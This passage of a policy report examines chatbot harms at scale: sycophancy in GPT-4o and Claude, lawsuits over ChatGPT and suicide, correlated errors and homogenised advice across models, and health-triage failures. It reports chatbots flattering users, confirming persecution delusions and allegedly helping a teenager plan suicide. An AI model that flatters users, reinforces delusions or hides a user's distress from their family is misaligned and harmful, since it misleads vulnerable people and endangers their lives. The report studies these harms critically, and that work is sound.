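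The same difficulty applies to deaths. More than 720,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, about nine in every 100,000. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people, or nearly 200 a day, even without chatbots. A model that raised or lowered that number by 1% would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and either change would be hard to see in national statistics.

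The higher a lawmaker sets the threshold for serious harm, the larger the share of distressed users a model would have to harm to reach it. The smallest number in the table is the threshold California's SB 53 uses for deaths or serious injuries in a single catastrophe.

| People seriously harmed | Share of the 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania | Share of the 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning |
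|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 11,200 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 40 |

The shares in the first row are so small that at least one chatbot of this size would very likely reach them at some point. The last row holds only if the model makes things seriously worse for several percent of the people who show these signs, and there is no direct evidence for or against that. The figures cover only one week. Different people are in crisis in different weeks, so the groups are larger over a year, and a smaller share of each would need to be harmed to reach the same toll.

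OpenAI also had clinicians compare its models' answers in difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In automated grading of hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 released in August.

The rise from 27% to 92% suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model safer for people in distress. The August version was much stronger than GPT-4o at most tasks, but it improved at responding to people in distress after OpenAI trained it for this with advice from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI designed both the training and the test, so the improvement in real conversations is probably smaller. The company estimates that undesirable answers fell by 65% in actual use. The clinicians agreed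 with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable.

### Experiments on flattery

Researchers can't ethically assign people with psychosis to a flattering chatbot, so they have tested flattery on ordinary people with everyday problems. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

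The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a flattering model or a candid one. The flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. People who had talked to it rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences were about one point and half a point, respectively, on seven-point scales.

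In a separate experiment, believing the advice came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference. This weakens the case for rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, such as California's SB 243. Participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, which fits OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result from a different comparison. The researchers gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some participants then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one that the researchers had instructed to flatter more.

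The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people who had started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted it would push them apart. The more flattering version reduced the benefit but still didn't leave people further apart than those who had decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learned useful facts from the chatbot and allowed for its bias.

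The two studies are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with candid advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared flattering advice with no advice. A flattering chatbot can be worse than a candid one and still be better than none. The effect of flattery may also depend on the subject. Someone deciding how to invest can use new facts from a biased adviser, but an adviser's only information about a quarrel comes from the person describing it.

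*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tests another way that flattery can mislead, by selecting evidence.

Participants in this 2026 experiment tried to work out a hidden number rule from examples. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" will grow more certain after seeing 8, 10, 12, even if the real rule allows any rising sequence. A chatbot that offered only examples fitting the user's guess made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their wrong answers. A test for factual errors would not detect this problem, because the chatbot's examples can all be true.

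*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) extends this idea to long conversations by simulating users who reason perfectly from what they see. Some still became convinced of false beliefs. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them did so much less often, but the risk remained. Because this is a mathematical model, it shows that such a spiral is possible but does not measure how often real people fall into one.

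### Evidence from conversations with Claude

The best evidence on real conversations comes from a different chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", which it defines as a conversation leaving a person holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values.

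One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For distorted beliefs, a conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would be graded severe. The grades measure effects that a conversation could plausibly have. Anthropic published approximate rates for each level.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
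|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs. In some conversations it answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built more elaborate theories on each reply. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

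Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean 48,000 conversations with signs of distorted beliefs. The true rate could be higher, because people rarely return to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong, or lower, because the grader can make mistakes. Its grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a moderate case graded as severe as agreement.

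About 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less than three months old and close to the frontier. The problem therefore isn't limited to ageing models like GPT-4o. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Anthropic reports that its newer models flatter less. The rise may reflect who chose to send ratings, or people bringing more personal problems to the chatbot.

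### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named SB 1119, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discussed suicide with him for months, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his distress. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in its court reply that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the case concerns GPT-4o's usual behaviour.

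On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy a design feature particularly dangerous for adolescents. It accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance, and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Its account of Raine's death relies on his parents' lawsuit, so the two complaints are not independent evidence.

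Later that month, 42 state attorneys general jointly demanded information from OpenAI (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight states then filed separate suits on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

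OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it wants state rules to cover the whole industry. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the states' suits may predate that version. The states doubt that the current product is any safer, and the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

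No court seems to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. Chat logs can prove what the model wrote, and some of the quoted messages are appalling, but they can't show what the person would have done without ChatGPT. The states may not have to prove causation, because under consumer protection law a state can generally win by showing that a company misled people about how safe its product was. Such a win would not establish how many users ChatGPT harmed.

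### Which trigger would have caught GPT-4o

The EU's compute threshold probably covers GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, but the estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is almost four times the threshold. The estimate is well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used in California and South Korea, so the safety duties there probably wouldn't apply to GPT-4o.

The EU's duties came too late for GPT-4o. They began in August 2025, more than three months after the update that made the model flatter users. Because GPT-4o came out before they began, OpenAI has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, almost 18 months after the model's removal from ChatGPT.

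Earlier duties might not have helped much. OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering by accident, which probably falls outside harmful manipulation, the closest of the four risks listed in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI could have assessed effects on users' mental health as an additional risk, but it might not have. It could have tested thoroughly whether the model helped with weapons and cyberattacks, guarded the model's weights and still released the April update.

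A user threshold would have led to more suitable duties. The Digital Services Act requires large services to assess risks to mental well-being, and an auditor might have asked why OpenAI had no release test for a problem its staff had already discussed. But ChatGPT search still averaged just under the threshold number of users in the six months to March 2025, and the Commission didn't designate ChatGPT under the Act until six months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

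Even if ChatGPT had been designated, OpenAI might have released the update without a new assessment. It expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance, so it is unlikely to have classed the update as a feature with a critical effect on the risks. The update added no users and probably very little training compute, so it would not have triggered a threshold based on either. A law meant to prevent this failure would have to require tests of each significant update to a widely used model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and within a week of withdrawing the last one it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

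## The same advice given to millions

An adviser that millions of people share can do harm even when each answer looks reasonable, unlike GPT-4o's flattery, which was bad advice for the people who received it. Its users' ideas and choices may become less varied, which is called homogenisation. When the adviser makes a mistake, everyone who follows its advice makes the same one. Advice that works for one person can also fail when many people follow it, as when a navigation app sends thousands of drivers down the same side street.

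### A thousand farmers

Suppose two regions each have 1,000 farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. In the first, every farmer has a separate adviser, and each adviser is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. In the second, all 1,000 farmers ask the same adviser, who is also right 80% of the time.

| | Separate advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of farmers who choose wrongly | 200 | 200 |
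| Likely outcomes | 175 to 225 wrong, 95% of the time | Nobody wrong (80%) or everybody wrong (20%) |
| Chance that most farmers are wrong | Practically zero | 20% |

If each mistake costs $1,000, both regions lose $200,000 on average. The shared adviser does more damage only if losses grow faster than the number of mistakes, which they often do. When 200 farmers lose a harvest, the other 800 can lend them money and sell them food, but nobody in the region can help when all 1,000 lose it.

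Separate advisers also let people check what they hear. A farmer who asks five neighbours with separate advisers and follows the majority is right 94% of the time. If the five neighbours all use the same adviser, the farmer is right only 80% of the time.

The comparison assumes equal accuracy, but people may share an adviser because it is better. An adviser that was right 95% of the time would reduce the average number of mistakes to 50, though one time in 20 the whole region would still fail together. A shared mistake is also easier to correct, because a developer can fix a model for everyone at once.

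Real advisers fall between the two regions. If the correlation between any two farmers' errors were only 0.1, the number of wrong farmers would typically differ from 200 by about 127, compared with 13 for separate advisers. Adding more people would barely reduce the variation in the share who are wrong. Among a million people, that share would typically be about 13 percentage points away from 20% with a correlation of 0.1, but almost always within a tenth of a point of 20% if their advice were independent.

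### Two firms and one algorithm

Sharing an adviser can make decisions worse on average, even if the adviser is more accurate than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

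The proof needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have missed a good candidate. Under these conditions, however good the evaluators are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that both firms would choose to use, even though the firms would hire better people overall if neither used it.

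An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A large pool contains one outstanding candidate. Each firm's own evaluator ranks that person first 50% of the time, while the algorithm ranks them first 60% of the time and second 12%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, ignoring the rare cases in which two separate rankings wrongly favour the same person.

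| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5% | 35% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 36% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate is then 72%, compared with 75% if both had used their own evaluators. The second firm to use the algorithm gets only the algorithm's second choice, whereas a second evaluator would have assessed the candidates independently. The chance is highest, at 80%, when only one firm uses the algorithm, but neither wants to be the firm without it.

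The theorem does not show that every shared algorithm is harmful. If this one ranked the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time instead of 60%, both firms could use it and do better than with their evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market where employers follow advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

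### Stories and ideas

Most experiments on homogenisation concern writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. One group had no help, another could get one story idea from a language model, and a third could get up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from the model while readers as a group get less variety.

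Later experiments mostly had similar results. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in how similar their work was. The effect was stronger when the task limited the range of sensible answers than when it was open-ended. An earlier version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, estimated the increase at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from the AI groups would be higher than one from the other groups about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

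An effect of that size would be hard to notice in one classroom or office. It could matter more across a whole culture, but the experiments do not show what a society loses when its stories become slightly more alike.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that a loss of variety in how people think could be serious, because groups solve problems better when their members think differently. Their opinion piece synthesises earlier evidence and contains no new experiment. They cite evidence that when models polish people's writing, the writer's age, gender or politics becomes harder to predict from the text. They also acknowledge that standardisation has some benefits, such as easier coordination and less prejudice against people who write in a non-standard dialect.

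Sourati also expects chatbots to affect people who never use them. In Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an account from the researchers' university, Sourati says he would feel pressure to conform if many people around him thought and spoke in a certain way. The JRC's definition of reach counts only direct users, so it would leave out people affected in this way.

### Similar answers from different companies

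Advice might still vary if people used different companies' models and those models gave different answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions adapted from real conversations, collecting 50 answers per question from each model. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning practically identical. In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8.

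Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a short description of an iPhone case collection. Jiang and colleagues could not determine why the answers were so similar because companies keep their training data secret. The researchers suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote.

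These similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a varied set of answers would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported between companies is therefore about what answers with different ideas would score. Some of the effect remains, because answers to the same question scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

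Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, so two people who asked different models would both get a river metaphor about two-thirds of the time. But people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and *Artificial Hivemind* did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot but discarded them because they suspected that most came from language models.

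*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. So the similarity between different companies' models looks real, though smaller than the original scores suggest.

Models' answers may also be becoming less alike, at least for factual claims. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics relating to 12 countries and extracted 70 million claims from them. The variety of claims had risen substantially over three years. However, an earlier abstract of the study, *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, reports that nearly all the models still produced less varied claims than a basic web search. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, so a more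 capable model does not necessarily give its users a wider range of information.

### Shared mistakes

Similar answers do little harm if they are right. To find out whether models make the same mistakes, Kim and colleagues examined two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71. In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would have produced 33%. In the larger set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

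Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. In the smaller set, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. In the larger set, the difference was about seven points. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but when one does make a mistake, a person who checks with a second good model is more likely to get the same wrong answer.

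The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are tempting and people probably fall for the same ones. A fairer comparison would be with the mistakes of people who consult different human advisers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors make a second opinion less useful. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. By comparison, if 15 independent advisers were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

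In hiring, the same mistake can hurt an applicant at every firm. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so mistakes don't explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because those whom every firm likes can choose where to work.

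### Personal and moral advice

Stories and multiple-choice tests do not show what happens to people who take a model's advice. Several recent studies examine advice directly, but most measure what models recommend, not how the decisions turn out.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares popular human replies with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The replies addressed 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit, such as relationship problems and moral dilemmas. An AI grader sorted them into five approaches, including constructive reassurance, constructive challenge and neutral practical help. Depending on the model, 91% to 99.8% of the AI replies were reassuring, compared with 46% of the human ones.

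Similar training may explain why three companies' models behave so alike. Kumar and colleagues followed the open model Olmo-3-7B through its development and found that the share of reassuring replies rose from 27% to 74% after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The study measures the tone and approach of advice more than its content, so two reassuring replies could still recommend opposite decisions. The human replies were also not necessarily better. But if most people who ask whether to leave a job or a marriage need comfort and a minority need to be challenged, a model that nearly always comforts would fail that minority wherever it is used.

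Moral questions raise a different worry, because they may have no correct answer. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, argues that training a model towards one moral objective is a moral commitment, which millions of users inherit without choosing it. The evidence that this happens is mixed. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake, to six models. The models could argue either side almost equally well, but when a user asked for advice, they all moved towards their own opinions, by very different amounts. This suggests that different companies' models are less alike when they give moral advice than when they write metaphors.

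In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed dilemmas with a language model and then wrote their own advice. They borrowed wording from the model, and their values shifted temporarily towards personal concerns, but the researchers detected no convergence in the advice of people who had used the same company's model. One conversation is much less exposure than years of daily use, but the result is a reason not to assume that people adopt whatever a chatbot tells them.

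### Money and jobs

About half of adults in the United States and Britain report using language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on saving and investing, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed its answers. The advice would have moved most people closer to what standard economic theory recommends, with more savings and more money in diversified funds. Nearly all the simulated people had built up more than $10,000 by age 30. A Google model produced similar figures.

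In personal finance, similar advice from different companies looks like a benefit. Many people save too little or bet on single shares, and if fewer made those mistakes, people would behave more alike and be better off. Homogenisation can't be counted as a harm without asking what people would have done otherwise.

But the simulation draws investment returns from a model based on past American data, so it leaves out any effect that millions of people following the advice could have on the market. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and fewer shares when a request mentioned uncertainty about the economy. That is sensible for one household, but during a financial scare millions of people might mention the same news in the same week. If they all followed the advice, they would sell shares and cut spending together. Nobody has measured whether enough people would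 follow it to matter.

Financial advice can also be too uniform for the people who receive it. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 fictional clients with different ages, incomes and goals, and asked four OpenAI models to choose from 20 investment products for each client. For most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in predicting the advice, and income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4 used more of the information than the others, but two of its typical clients would still have had about 53% of their money in the same products. When the model searched the web first, the overlap rose to about 60%, perhaps because each search found the same popular products.

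Job advice can cause crowding more directly, since only one person can fill a vacancy. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) points out that a system which ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker may recommend the same one to many people, reducing everyone's chance of getting it. If a chatbot sends 200 equally qualified people to one vacancy, 199 will not get the job, however well it suits them. The system could limit how often it recommends each vacancy and match job seekers to vacancies as a group. But a chatbot that answers one person at a time has no record of what it recommended to others unless its developer builds one, and it has no access to the recommendations of rival chatbots.

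### AI traders

Financial regulators worry that AI will make markets move together. Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify volatility.

An experiment by Federal Reserve staff seems at first to suggest the opposite. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports giving four language models a task from a 2009 study in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private signal about the value and saw earlier trades. A trader who ignored the signal to copy the others was herding. The models relied on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Earlier trades overrode the models' signals in 0%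 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and even then the models tended to trade against the market.

This result is reassuring about imitation, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a shared adviser, because every AI trader in the experiment received its own signal. Investors who ask the same model about the same news have no separate signals, so they can all buy together without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave the effects of many traders using the same model to other research.

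In one variation, where red meant good news and green meant bad news, the models made very few rational decisions. People might find this confusing too, but a quirk in a widely used model could mislead all its users on the same day.

Other experiments give conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI traders kept prices closer to an asset's real value than people did, but their final portfolios were also more alike. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that different models behaved very differently in a laboratory market with six traders, so a market with several of them might be quite varied. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading, notes that none of the studies it reviewed had applied the standard measures of herding to live AI trading.

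### Attempts to restore variety

Developers can make a model's suggestions more varied without training a new model. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment. The researchers instructed a model to write as ten different characters, produced 300 story plots and offered them to writers. Stories written with these plots were as varied as stories written without AI, so homogenisation in that setting came partly from how the model was used.

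Rewording a request also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the answers that a grader could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

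Variety is harder to add to advice than to stories, because unusual advice may be wrong. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B to imitate human replies, the model's advice became varied again, but much of its new criticism was cynical, and experienced advice-givers preferred the original model. A better method was to take only the approach from human replies, let the model write the words, and then reward quality. The raters expected this version to help people more in the long term, but also thought it more likely to do harm.

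Personalisation, which lets a model treat users differently, reduced homogenisation in one study but did not remove it. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect*, had GPT-4o repeatedly choose between two Facebook pages that a person already followed, using 1,000 people's profiles. With no information about the person, it favoured popular pages. With a personal profile, it favoured them much less, but its choices for each person covered a narrower range of topics and were still slightly more mainstream than the person's choices without the model.

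Giving a model a user's profile can also lead it to leave out useful options. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), the share of useful items that GPT-5.4 offered fell from 87% to 34% when it had the user's profile. For people seeking advice, the chance that the model left something out varied with their age, gender and physical health.

### Counting users one service at a time

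A user threshold applied to each service separately doesn't account for different companies' chatbots giving similar advice. Suppose five chatbots each have 30 million monthly users in the EU and give much the same advice. Up to 150 million people receive it, but no chatbot reaches the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. If the five companies merged their chatbots, the new service would be far above the threshold, even though the advice was the same.

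How much the threshold misses depends on how similar the companies' answers are. Suppose two people who ask the same model get the same answer 90% of the time, and two who ask different companies' models get the same answer 70% of the time. With five equally popular chatbots, two randomly chosen users would get the same answer 74% of the time:

(1/5 × 90%) + (4/5 × 70%) = 74%.

If everyone used one chatbot, two people asking the same question would get the same advice 90% of the time. Dividing the market among five companies would help only a little if their models usually agreed with each other. But if different companies' models agreed only 30% of the time, the figure with five equally popular chatbots would be 42%, and one dominant chatbot would be a much larger problem than five smaller ones. A user threshold makes more sense in that second case. The metaphors about time resemble the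 first case, whereas the trading experiment in *Machine Spirits* and the contested questions in *Advising or Convincing?* may be closer to the second.

Lowering the threshold to 25 million would cover all five chatbots, but each company would still assess only its own service. Its answers might look harmless on their own, just as a bank's decision to sell shares looks prudent until every other bank does the same. A compute threshold could cover all five models regardless of popularity, and the more accurate models make the most similar errors. But the duties this triggers in the EU focus on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and a developer could fulfil them without comparing its model's ordinary advice with that of other models.

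A regulator could ask the leading models the same few thousand questions about money, work and family life every few months, record how often they made the same mistake, and weight the results by each model's number of users. User counts would then help measure the problem without deciding which companies were part of it. The test would cost little compared with auditing a large platform, and it would cover small services built on the same models.

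## Health answers and political persuasion

Better models should reduce some of the harm of wide use, because they make fewer mistakes. But they could increase harm that comes from things models do well, such as changing people's minds. Experiments on health advice and political persuasion give evidence on both effects.

### How many people ask about health

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asked about healthcare each week in January 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June, more than 230 million people a week were asking about health and wellness.

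*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, but the cost of care and difficulty getting it were also reasons, particularly for younger adults. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults asked chatbots for health information at least once a month.

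Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful. This is weak evidence that the information is accurate, because people who need to ask for a diagnosis can't easily tell a good one from a bad one.

### The Oxford trial

A model can contain a great deal of medical knowledge and still fail to help the person consulting it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial, led by Andrew Bean, with nearly 1,300 members of the public. Participants received scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. They had to work out what might be wrong and whether to see a family doctor, go to hospital or do something else. Some used a language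 model, and a control group used other sources, such as web searches or their own judgement.

The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers tested them alone. The figure fell below 34.5% when participants questioned the models, and these participants did no better than the control group.

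Participants often didn't know which details the model needed. Small changes in wording could produce very different answers, and many answers mixed good and bad advice that users couldn't tell apart. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji attributes the problems both to users, who left out information or misread the reply, and to models, which sometimes gave too much weight to a single term.

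This limits the benefit of giving a model more medical knowledge. If users keep losing the same share of a model's correct answers, raising the model's score from 94.9% to 100% would raise theirs only from 34.5% to about 36%. A model would help more by asking about symptoms the user forgot to mention and then giving one clear recommendation. Those are capabilities too, but medical exams don't measure them. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may be much better at getting the relevant details from patients. Testing that would take another trial with ordinary users.

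### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how well it performed triage, or judging how urgent a case is (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. For each version, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

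ChatGPT Health chose the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. That result is the headline of Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), but the 64 responses came from only four cases. Two involved an asthma attack and two involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. For each condition, one case included test results and the other did not.

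Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and all 128 responses were correct. Including these responses would lower the share of missed emergencies to 17%. The researchers didn't choose the cases to match the mix that patients bring, so neither percentage estimates how often the product would miss a real emergency.

The chatbot made the opposite mistake with minor complaints. It told 65% of the patients who only needed to stay at home to seek more care, usually a doctor's appointment, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. This is a small nuisance for one patient, but the burden on doctors grows with the number of users. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users had such a complaint, and 65% of them made an unnecessary appointment, doctors would see about 1.5 million extra patients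 a week.

A separate safeguard, a banner directing suicidal users to a crisis line, appeared in only four of 14 cases. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method of suicide than for patients who had. A model with more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily fix this, since the fault may lie in the software that decides when to show the banner.

OpenAI replied that it had designed the product for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection" of how the product performs. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the test was, if anything, too easy, because real patients describe their symptoms less completely. The Oxford trial partly supports them, since its participants could hold a conversation and still did badly, although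 they used older models.

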